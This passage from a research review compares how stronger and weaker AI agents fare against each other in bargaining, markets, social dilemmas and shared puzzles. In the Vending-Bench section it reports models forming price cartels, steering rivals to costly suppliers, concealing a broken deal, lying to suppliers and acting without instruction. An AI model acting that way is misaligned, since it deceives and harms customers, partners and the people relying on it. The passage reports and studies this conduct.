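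Opus agents got better prices than Haiku agents, by $2.68 when selling and $2.45 when buying. People with an Opus agent also completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. That is a large difference, since the average was between five and six deals per person (186 deals among 69 people, counting each deal for both buyer and seller). It isn't clear that the extra deals came from selling. An item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell if Opus offered it, but this could be chance.

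Random assignment of models makes these comparisons fairly trustworthy. For 44 items, Opus was the seller in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. As Anthropic acknowledges, the price estimates could still be biased, because they cover only completed deals and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones.

People rated the two models' deals equally fair and were about equally satisfied with them. Twenty-eight people had Opus as their agent in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. They ranked the two sets of purchases and sales without knowing which model had made each. Seventeen preferred the Opus set and 11 the Haiku set, a split that chance could easily produce in so small a group.

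Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference either. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explains nearly all of the difference. They were no more likely to sell, and buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less. Since people chose their own instructions, this is weaker evidence than the comparison between models, but it suggests that an owner can't make up for a weaker agent by telling it to be tough.

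The experiment had no all-Haiku market, so it can't fully measure harm. Prices provide a partial measure, because some deals in the mixed markets must have been between two Haiku agents. If the seller's and buyer's effects on price add up, as Anthropic's estimate assumes, a Haiku seller got about $2.45 less from an Opus buyer than from a Haiku buyer, and a Haiku buyer paid about $2.68 more to an Opus seller than to a Haiku seller.

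Nobody knows how many deals the Haiku agents would have made among themselves. They might have made fewer, because neither side would have been good at spotting a match, or more, because no Opus agent would have taken the best items first.

### Cheap sellers and careless buyers

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a larger simulation, found a similar pattern in prices and gives more detail on the sources of the weaker side's losses. Nine models haggled over real products, from electronic devices to houses. The buyer knew the list price and its own budget, and the seller also knew an estimated wholesale cost. All nine models are now several generations old, and the weakest, GPT-3.5, was already far behind the others at the time.

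To isolate the effect of size, Zhu and colleagues used six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. Larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller discounts as sellers, both against each other and against a strong outside model, DeepSeek-R1.

They then estimated what a weak agent costs its owner, using negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as the benchmark. Three weaker models paid 1 to 2% more than the benchmark when they bought from DeepSeek-R1 and received 7 to 14% less when they sold to it. These averages give most weight to the most expensive items. Because they compare a weak agent with a strong one in the same role, they show what a person would gain by upgrading, not what a weak agent loses by facing a strong agent instead of another weak one.

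In the same study, when GPT-3.5 was the seller, the average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points across all nine buyers, including GPT-3.5 itself. It sold at low prices to everyone, so its 14% shortfall against DeepSeek-R1 came almost entirely from its own weak selling and very little from the buyer's strength.

For GPT-3.5 buyers, however, the average discount varied by up to 14.9 points depending on the seller. As a seller, GPT-3.5 gave every buyer a similar, generous discount, so a GPT-3.5 buyer probably did much better with another GPT-3.5 than with a strong seller. Getting a smaller discount from the strong seller counts as harm, although a competent seller would never have offered the larger one.

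Weak models also made mistakes on their own. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to pay more than its budget about 12% of the time and sold below cost about 8% of the time. Both figures were around 6% for GPT-3.5 and near or below 1% for the best models.

The one sign of targeting is that some buyers with large budgets paid more than the list price. Zhu and colleagues read a sample of the conversations and found that the seller had often asked for the buyer's budget early on, and the buyer had revealed it despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary. The seller then moved its offer towards that figure, and the buyer accepted. A seller that bases its price on what a buyer has revealed is targeting that buyer, although asking for a budget takes little sophistication. The buyer's capability mattered more here, because the DeepSeek models and the newer OpenAI ones never overpaid in this way.

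Even without such a slip, buyers with larger budgets tended to settle early. The average discount was almost nine points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest, although the buyer's instructions were always to get the best price.

### A case where the weaker agent loses

The supply-chain study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, has the comparison that Project Deal lacks. In its 9,840 simulated negotiations, a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity of goods and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. A badly chosen quantity reduced their combined profit, so they had to work out a good quantity together as well as divide the profit.

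When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the most capable models achieved 98.9% of the highest possible joint profit and the least capable achieved 91.0%. In 19.2% of the negotiations between the least capable models, one side accepted a contract that would lose it money, even though its opponent was no stronger. The most capable models never accepted such a contract.

In these same-model negotiations, capability accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in total profit that the researchers could explain, but only 8% of the variation in how the two sides split it. The 8% figure is weak evidence about exploitation, because neither side had the more capable model.

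The more informative pairs are the mixed ones, which matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the less capable GPT-5-mini. Each model played both buyer and seller, and the table gives the buyer's share of the total profit.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52.3% | 41.9% |

As a buyer, GPT-5-mini got 41.9% of the total profit when trading with another GPT-5-mini, but only 35.2% with GPT-5.2. As a seller, it got 58.1% with another GPT-5-mini and 47.7% with GPT-5.2. Its average share over both roles fell from 50% to about 41%. The mixed pairs made about the same total profit as the same-model pairs, so the weaker model earned less than its partner and less than it would have with another GPT-5-mini.

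The table also offers weak evidence of targeting. Using GPT-5.2 as the buyer instead of GPT-5-mini gained 2.7 points when the seller was GPT-5.2 and 10.4 points when the seller was GPT-5-mini. If GPT-5.2 were just a better bargainer against every seller, the two gains should have been about equal. GPT-5.2 may have noticed that the weaker seller was giving way and pressed harder, or it may have pressed equally hard both times and only the weaker seller gave way. The shares alone are not enough to tell which happened. As a seller, GPT-5.2 did only slightly better against GPT-5-mini than against another GPT-5.2.

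Patience affected how agents split the profit more than capability did. Each agent had a number that set how much of its profit's value remained after each extra round of talks. A patient agent had 0.9, so a profit agreed one round later was worth 90% as much to it. An impatient agent had 0.4, so the same delay left only 40%. Both agents knew both numbers. In the negotiations involving GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share averaged about 67% when only the buyer was patient and 26% when only the seller was. The largest difference due to capability was about 17 points.

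An agent's owner can choose that number. In a further test, the researchers assumed that a seller's owner really valued a one-round delay at 0.7. Seven of the nine models earned more for that owner when their instructions said 0.9. This result need not conflict with Anthropic's finding about aggressive instructions, because those ask for a tone, while the 0.9 instruction changes how much the agent loses by waiting, which the other side is also told.

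The stronger side is harder to identify when the models come from different companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max were each their maker's top model in the study. Across both roles and both opponents, Gemini took about 57% of the profit, GPT-5.2 49% and Qwen 44%. Gemini opened by claiming 82 to 92% of the profit for itself, while Qwen, when selling, tended to add a small margin to its costs and wait for a reply.

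Qwen did worse against other companies' models than against a copy of itself only as a buyer, when its share fell from 91% to about 60%. As a seller, its share rose from about 9% to 27%. A firm that used Qwen only to sell would therefore prefer to face the tougher models, even though Qwen lost to them overall.

### A simulated year of competition

In simulations run by the AI company Andon Labs, agents meet the same partners repeatedly, unlike the agents described above. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and its score is the money in the bank at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They choose suppliers, set prices, deal with complaints and can email one another.

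In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the three models each ran a vending business alone six times and then competed in four Arena games.

| Model | Alone | In competition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished well ahead on average. But it was even further ahead when each model worked alone, so its lead didn't depend on taking anything from the other two. Competition reduced the strongest model's results the most and the weakest model's the least. Games between three copies of Opus 5.5 would be needed to show whether GPT-6 Sol harmed Opus 5.5, and four games are too few to conclude much from the smaller differences.

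Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year. The best model on the leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra, made about a quarter of that, so a model has much more to gain by running its own machine well than by undermining a competitor.

Some models tried to undermine competitors. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and that it deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers. Customers paid for the cartel, but the supplier referrals were an attempt to harm rivals by misleading them.

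Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5's longer-term plan to become a competitor's wholesaler. The model aimed to dictate the competitor's prices by "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The plan depended on what that particular competitor needed, so it is a clear case of intended targeting, but it isn't evidence that the competitor ended up with less money.

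In a later round, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3 broke one, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, which drew on TechCrunch's coverage. After dropping a deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 did not disclose this for a week, while both it and GPT-5.6 Sol undercut Kimi K3's prices. Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being instructed to, and offered the others bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

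This behaviour fits the theory of strategic deception, because a model that keeps a partner believing in an agreement it has already abandoned is profiting from a false belief. But the reports don't separate what Kimi K3 lost through the broken deal from what it would have lost in an ordinary price war.

The suppliers were easier to fool than the competitors. In one of its solo runs, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. All three models in the September round lied to suppliers by this standard.

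Winning doesn't seem to depend on dishonesty. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds but lost to GPT-5.5, which used no such tactics. That account came from Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, but Andon Labs also says GPT-5.5 scored well without misconduct.

How a model treats its rivals can also change abruptly from one version to the next. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in its own games and rejected it every time.

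## Experiments with unequal AI agents in social dilemmas and joint tasks

In social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, a capable agent has to weigh what it could take from its partner against what the two could earn together. In experiments with language models, the less cooperative agent often earned more, and it wasn't always the more capable one.

### Tournaments in which winners multiply

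Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments that imitated natural selection. Most tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google Gemini model and ten simple programs, including tit-for-tat and one that chose at random. The payoffs were the same as Press and Dyson's, with 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector, whose partner got 0.

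Each tournament had five phases, and in each phase every player played one match against every other player. Between phases, types that had scored above average per round tended to gain copies, while the rest tended to lose them. The researchers also varied the probability that a match would end after each round, and told the models what it was.

The table covers the tournaments with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both small models that are now well out of date. Each started with two copies.

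| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini's cooperation rate | GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate | Gemini copies at the end | GPT-4o mini copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 10%, with a random player always present | 84% | 87% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, which leaves hardly any time for retaliation. Gemini defected almost every time. GPT-4o mini defected only after its opponent had, and died out after two phases. Two copies of GPT-4o mini playing each other would usually have earned 3 each per round. When GPT-4o mini met Gemini, it usually got 0 in the first round while Gemini got 5, so there was both a payoff gap and harm. The two models' averages over the whole tournament were close, at 2.21 and 2.17 a round, probably because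 Gemini's average includes the later phases, when it mostly met other defectors and earned 1.

Gemini defected against nearly everyone, so it doesn't seem to have been targeting GPT-4o mini. The models gave a written reason for every move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other models classify a sample of these reasons. In the 75% tournament, Gemini mentioned how soon the match might end in 146 of 148 reasons, but discussed its opponent in only 44 of 147. It mentioned the time horizon and still cooperated only once, when it miscalculated that the match would last four rounds. The only other survivor was a variant of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting, so success in this tournament didn't require sophistication.

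In longer matches, Gemini usually cooperated. After a round in which both players had cooperated, it cooperated again at least 98% of the time. But after defecting against a cooperator, it returned to cooperation only 20% of the time in the 10% tournament and 13% in the 25% one. The figures for GPT-4o mini were 33% and 56%. Gemini may have been taking advantage of partners who seemed slow to retaliate, which would be targeting, or it may have expected retaliation and defected again to protect itself.

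This harsher style brought no clear benefit when matches were long. In the basic 10% tournament, the biggest winner was a short program that grew from two copies to seven. It estimated which of four simple strategies its opponent was using and played the best response to the most likely one. So predicting the opponent helped, but one step of reasoning was enough.

More capable models also cooperated more in these tournaments. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, the cooperation rate rose from 63% to 85% between the older and newer Gemini models, and from 81% to 88% between OpenAI's.

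In a final tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros added Claude 3 Haiku and removed most of the simple programs. All three language models cooperated more than 92% of the time. After a round in which it cooperated and its opponent defected, Claude cooperated again 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Each model started with four copies. Gemini finished with six, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three, so Claude did better than GPT-4o mini despite being more forgiving. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and a difference of one or two copies could easily be chance.

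### Promises in mixed groups

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *When Agents Lie*. They mixed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, the least capable of the three, in groups of five. Each group played one of six games for ten rounds, and they repeated each combination 20 times.

In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, and then the agents took turns publicly announcing what they would do. After seeing all the announcements, each agent chose its action, which didn't have to match what it had said. At the end of the round, it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

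In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish costs $8 and is worth $10 to the person eating it, while a cheap one costs $2 and is worth $5. Switching to the expensive dish is worth $5 more to a diner and adds $6 to the bill, of which that diner pays $1.20. Each diner therefore does better by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order. But if everyone orders it, each gains $2 after paying, compared with $3 if everyone orders the cheap one.

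In the El Farol Bar game, each player decides whether to go to a bar or stay at home. Those who go get $10 if fewer than half the group turn up, and lose $5 otherwise. Staying at home pays nothing. In a group of five, at most two players can win the $10.

The table gives average payoffs per round for groups in which one agent differed from the other four and announced first. The last two columns show what each model earned in groups made up only of that model.

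| Game | Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent's payoff | Others' payoff | Lone agent's model among its own kind | Others' model among its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 | 2.00 | 2.99 |
| Diner's Dilemma | GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 | 2.00 | 2.99 |
| Diner's Dilemma | Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | 2.99 | 2.00 |
| Diner's Dilemma | Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 | 2.99 | 2.00 |
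| Diner's Dilemma | Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| El Farol Bar | Claude | Llama | 7.40 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| El Farol Bar | Llama | Claude | −0.35 | −1.57 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| El Farol Bar | Llama | GPT | 1.34 | −0.37 | 0.01 | −0.88 |

The Diner's Dilemma results pass the first two tests for exploitation. A lone Claude among Llamas earned about three times as much as the Llamas, and each Llama earned about a dollar less than it would have in an all-Llama group. A lone Llama among Claudes earned almost nothing.

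There is little sign that Claude was targeting Llama, since it also ordered the expensive dish in nearly every round with other Claudes and with GPT. It also didn't need to lie to earn more than the Llamas. When the lone Claude announced last instead of first, it went back on its word in only 15% of rounds but still earned $3.56 more than they did.

GPT's choices depended on who its partners were and whether it announced first or last. Everyone pays the same share of the bill, so a difference in payoffs comes entirely from how often each agent orders the expensive dish. The payoffs imply that a lone GPT among Llamas ordered it only about a third of the time when it announced first, although GPT always ordered it in all-GPT groups. When the lone GPT announced last, it ordered the expensive dish almost every time and earned $4.49 more than the Llamas.

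In the El Farol game, the more capable models didn't always earn more. A single Llama in a group of Claudes or GPTs earned more than the others, mostly by staying at home while too many of them went to the bar. The Claudes also earned less than in an all-Claude group, perhaps because the Llama usually announced one thing and did another.

A lone Claude among Llamas earned far more than they did by going to the empty bar. This took nothing from the Llamas, who nearly always stayed at home, even when they played only with each other. Shi and colleagues describe the gaps in this game as minimal, but their full results include a gap of $8.51 between the Llamas and a lone Claude that announced last.

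Something similar happened in a fishing game, in which five agents could safely catch 15 fish between them but would lose everything if they caught more. Llamas playing by themselves averaged 2.05 fish each and left the rest. When a lone Claude played with them and announced first, it averaged 3.58 fish, while the Llamas averaged 2.08, about the same as before.

### Do the models disagree about what a promise means?

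Differences in depth of reasoning can't easily explain the results in the Diner's Dilemma. Players at level 1 and above should all make the selfish choice and order the expensive dish, just as they should all defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

Shi and colleagues suggest instead that the models interpret announcements differently. On their account, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment the group can coordinate around, so if others say they will order the cheap dish, it does the same. Claude and GPT treat announcements as what game theorists call cheap talk, messages that are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs. In a mixed group, Llama therefore keeps to what it takes to be an agreement, while the other models don't think they have made one.

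This account competes with the level-k explanation because both predict that one side will be deceived. In Crawford's model of lying, a naive player believes a message because it doesn't consider why the sender chose it. But an agent that takes promises seriously may be following a convention that works well among agents that share it, rather than thinking less. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, five Llamas playing together earned $2.99 each, while five Claudes earned only $2.00 each.

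The gaps appeared in the first round, before the agents had seen one another play, and persisted through all ten rounds. This timing fits a difference in convention better than it fits agents gradually learning to exploit a partner.

Other results fit the account less well. In all-Llama groups, the agents went back on their announcements in 98% of rounds, usually by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. An agent that thought announcements were binding would be unlikely to do this. And when a lone Llama announced first in a group of Claudes, Llama's choices matched the Claudes' announcements 55% of the time, while the Claudes' choices matched Llama's announcement 80% of the time. We would expect the opposite if Llama were following the others' announcements, although some of these matches could be coincidental.

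A simpler possibility is that Llama is more inclined to order the cheap dish, whatever anyone says. Telling every agent whether announcements are binding, which Shi and colleagues propose as future work, could separate these explanations. The gap should shrink if it came from a misunderstanding and remain if Llama is just more cooperative.

### Do reasoning models free-ride?

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, which is different from depth of reasoning in the level-k sense. Still, if longer thinking makes models more selfish, reasoning models might gain at the expense of models that answer straight away.

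Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested this with a four-player public goods game. Each player either puts its points into a shared pot or keeps them. The pot doubles and the players divide it equally, so each point contributed becomes two points for the group but returns only half a point to the contributor. The table shows how often models contributed in 100 single-round trials.

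| Developer | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version) | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both modes) | 99% | 93% |

The reasoning itself seems at least partly responsible. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through 15 steps before deciding, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. Claude was an exception, since its contributions hardly changed.

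The researchers then mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups that played ten rounds. Within these groups, o1 earned more because it contributed less and still received its share of the pot. Groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. GPT-4o earned less than the average in its mixed group, and that average was lower than in an all-GPT-4o group, so the payoff gap clearly came with harm to GPT-4o, which earned less than it did among its own kind.

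o1 doesn't seem to have been targeting GPT-4o, though. It contributed about 20% of the time at the start, before it had seen what anyone else would do, as in the single-round game. It then contributed more often when playing with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o contributed less. In groups with two of each model, the overall contribution rate ended below 50%.

Any advantage o1 gained from its reasoning was only over more generous partners. Agents in all-o1 groups finished with an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 in all-GPT-4o groups.

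Li and Shirado also didn't tell the models in advance that they would play repeatedly, only that future interactions were uncertain. Keeping everything is the selfish best response in a one-shot game, so o1 may have reasoned correctly about a single round when it was actually playing ten. The results don't show how it would have behaved if it had known that its partners could respond in later rounds.

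Some other reasoning models also free-rode in longer games. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. An agent counted as a free rider if it contributed a quarter of its tokens or less. Four models without extended reasoning never free-rode, while o1-mini did so 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%.

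More reasoning didn't steadily increase free-riding, however. OpenAI's o3-mini free-rode 7% of the time on its low reasoning setting, never on medium and 30% of the time on high. It contributed more tokens on average on high than on low but earned fewer, about 37 a round compared with 44. Heavy use of punishment may partly explain this, because each punishment cost one token and took three from the player punished.

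Each of these groups contained only copies of a single model, so Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues couldn't test whether free riders gain by exploiting other models. Their results show that a model that tends to free-ride does badly when grouped with copies of itself.

The newer models in the experiments by Shi and colleagues don't follow a simple pattern either. The public goods game gave each of five agents 5 tokens a round, multiplied their contributions by 1.5 and divided the result among them. The average payoffs imply that Claude Opus 4.6 contributed nothing in the first round and about two tokens by the tenth, while Llama's contributions fell from about two tokens to less than half a token. GPT-5.2 contributed little at the start and almost nothing at the end.

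When these models played together, the gaps in earnings were small. A single GPT-5.2 agent that announced first in a group of Claude agents earned 0.34 tokens more per round than they did, and the Claude agents earned 0.21 tokens less than they did in an all-Claude group. This harm was mild, and GPT-5.2 had also contributed very little in groups made up only of GPT-5.2 agents.

A model's instructions can also change how cooperative it is. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) moved copies of Gemini Pro from Nash equilibrium play to cooperation by changing only the prompt.

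### Strong and weak partners on the same puzzle

When two agents share a single result, the stronger one can't do better than the weaker one, but the weaker one may either gain from its help or just lower the result. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 32 kinds of puzzle, such as mazes, timetables and family trees, to test which happens. Each agent saw only part of the puzzle, and the two had to exchange messages to solve it. They received one score between 0 and 1 for their joint answer.

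The researchers paired three strong models with GPT-4.1 nano, a much weaker one. The table shows average scores, which for mixed pairs cover both speaking orders.

| Strong model | Two copies of the strong model | Strong model with GPT-4.1 nano | Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.35 |

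The weaker model benefited from having a strong partner, doing about twice as well as it did with a copy of itself. The strong models scored 0.08 to 0.20 lower with the weaker model than with their own copies. All three mixed pairs got nearly the same score, which suggests that beyond a certain point, the weaker partner limited the result and a better strong partner didn't help much.

Every model did at least as well with the whole puzzle to itself as it did with a partner. GPT-5 scored 0.99 alone and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95, so both lost more than 0.2 by working with GPT-4.1 nano. Sun and colleagues found that the weakest models lost about half their solo score when paired with a copy of themselves. If that holds for GPT-4.1 nano, it would score about 0.7 alone, roughly what it got with a strong partner. But working alone is only realistic when one agent can have all the information,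 and people often use several agents because one can't.

Sun and colleagues also used a formula from cooperative game theory to divide each pair's score between its members. Each partner's share was less than the score two copies of its own model would get. But the agents never received separate rewards, so this doesn't mean the weaker one lost anything.

Most of the loss came from poor communication. An agent given both partial views of a puzzle scored 93 to 99% of what it scored with the complete version. In conversation, agents stated things neither had seen, failed to ask for what they didn't know, or accepted a partner's answer without checking it. Telling agents to avoid these mistakes recovered about 38% of the loss when both agents were the same model. A strong agent that followed such instructions would have no reason to hide anything from a weaker partner, because the partner's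 mistakes would lower its own score too.

Mixing strong and weak models also raised the average result. Two pairs that each combined Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1 nano would average 0.73, while one pair of Sonnets and one pair of nanos would average 0.61. Proto and colleagues found the same pattern in people playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Weak agents benefit only if strong agents work with them. If a GPT-5 agent could choose its partner, its owner would prefer another GPT-5, which would raise the agent's score from 0.73 to 0.93. If every strong agent did the same, the weak ones would be left with each other and their scores would fall back to 0.35. In joint tasks like these, exclusion may be a greater risk to weak agents than exploitation.

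## Where findings about people do not carry over to AI agents

In laboratory games, people usually stop after one or two steps of reasoning, vary in how many steps they take, and mostly act on their beliefs about the other players. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models assume all three. Language models differ from people in each of these respects, and not every difference favors the stronger agent.

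### Why familiar games reveal little about a model's depth

A game can reveal a player's level only if each level makes a different choice, and in many well-known games some levels make the same one. Suppose two players each claim some of ten coins, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than ten. If a level-0 player claims six, a level-1 player claims the other four, and a level-2 player claims six again. A claim of six could therefore come from no reasoning or from two steps of it. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) points out this problem in a bargaining game that other researchers had used to measure depth of reasoning.

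Language models were probably trained on many of the papers written over decades about the guessing game and the 11–20 game, so a model that picks a low number may be recalling the answer instead of working it out. Zhang and Sarkar cite one study in which models did much worse when randomly generated payoffs replaced the named games. In another study, researchers changed the payoffs of familiar games, and the models kept playing the textbook strategy when it was no longer the equilibrium.

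Both problems affect the levels that Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated in *CHBench*. They had six language models, all now well out of date, play 15 games for 30 rounds each. Four of the games were classics such as the prisoner's dilemma and Hawk-Dove, and the rest were randomly generated. The average levels were between about 0.4 and 1.2, lower than the usual estimate of 1.5 for people. But every level from 1 up defects in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that cooperates there looks less strategic than it may be. *CHBench* argues that nothing could have leaked from training because a classic game can have many different payoffs, but the models that kept to the textbook strategy after the payoffs changed are evidence against this.

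### Ten steps of reasoning

Zhang and Sarkar built four games in which almost every level up to 10 makes a different choice. In their version of the 11–20 game, two players each ask for a whole number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets 24 more, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets 8 more. The familiar tactic of undercutting by one is now a mistake, since against a request for 70, asking for 69 earns 77 and asking for 68 earns 92. Level 0 asks for 70, and each higher level asks for 2 less, down to 50 at level 10.

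A model could solve this game by spotting the pattern and multiplying. To guard against that, another game places five players in a ring, where each player's payoff depends on both neighbours. The correct choices, from level 0 up, are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12 and so on, so a model that keeps subtracting 3 goes wrong at the fourth step.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, and two fairly small models that anyone can download, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level of reasoning. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to work out the level itself. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models.

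| Game | Opponent's level stated | Level inferred from past moves |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 variant | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Ring game | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which both sides pay their bids | 54–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a prize of 20 | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

When the prompt stated the level, Claude scored lowest in every game. Each step of its reasoning was correct, but when more than four steps were needed, it usually stopped one short. If the opponent asks for 60, for example, the right reply is 58, which earns 82, while stopping one step short at 60 earns only 60. The settings may be partly responsible, since the researchers requested extended reasoning from Qwen and Gemma but left Claude and DeepSeek on their defaults.

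Experiments designed to find the deepest reasoning in people have found at most about four steps. These models can therefore go much further than people when told how many steps to take, but they may not do so unprompted. Zhang and Sarkar cite a repeat of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games in which reasoning models took about three steps, compared with fewer than two for people.

The argument that shallow agents can't avoid being manipulated assumes that the deeper agent can reason past a limit its partner can't. If small models can manage nine or ten steps of reasoning, a stronger model has little to gain by going further, so this kind of exploitation is less likely between AI agents. A person dealing with an AI agent has less protection, because people can manage far fewer steps.

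### Working out a partner's level

Agents in a market don't come with a description of how deeply they reason, so the results for inferred levels are more relevant to exploitation. Those results look very poor in two of the games, though much of the drop seems to come from the scoring.

The opponents' past moves contained random variation, but Zhang and Sarkar counted a reply as correct only if it was the best response to the opponent's level, even when another reply would have done better against the recorded moves. In the auction, for example, the higher bidder wins 12, a tie gives each side 6, and both pay what they bid. A level-2 opponent usually bids 2, so the reply counted as correct is 3. But under the formula that produced the past moves, this opponent bids 2 only about 63% of the time and 3 about 23% of the time, and most of the remaining bids are higher. Against this mixture, a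 bid of 3 earns about 6.0 on average and a bid of 4 earns about 6.9. A model that chose the best reply to the recorded moves would therefore be marked wrong, and most of the wrong answers in this game were only one step away from the reply counted as correct.

Moves varied even more in the prize-division game. Against a level-1 opponent, the reply counted as correct earns about 5.9 on average, while a smaller demand would earn about 10.5.

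The opponents in the 11–20 variant were much more consistent, and the models did well against them. Even one of their apparent failures was sensible. Facing the deepest opponent, they asked for 70 instead of 50 in 64 of 80 trials, and by the same formula, asking for 50 would have earned only about 68 on average.

Models can therefore identify a partner's level from a clear record of its choices and adjust to that level, which makes targeting more likely. The low scores in the other games are weak evidence that models can't do the same with a noisy record.

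### Knowing what a partner wants without gaining from it

When Zhang and Sarkar told the models their opponent's level, the models' choices nearly always fitted the beliefs they had written down, as level-k theory assumes. Smaller models may be less consistent. A guessing-game study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found mismatches between smaller models' beliefs, goals and intentions, which led to worse play.

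A negotiation is harder because an agent has to use its beliefs over many turns. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the language model Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The two sides had to agree on ten terms, including the price, delivery date and warranty, and each cared about different ones. The researchers sometimes gave one or both sides a ranked summary of the other's priorities.

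| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Each side's result is scored so that 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is that side's ideal contract. When only the seller had the information, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The seller's loss is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller.

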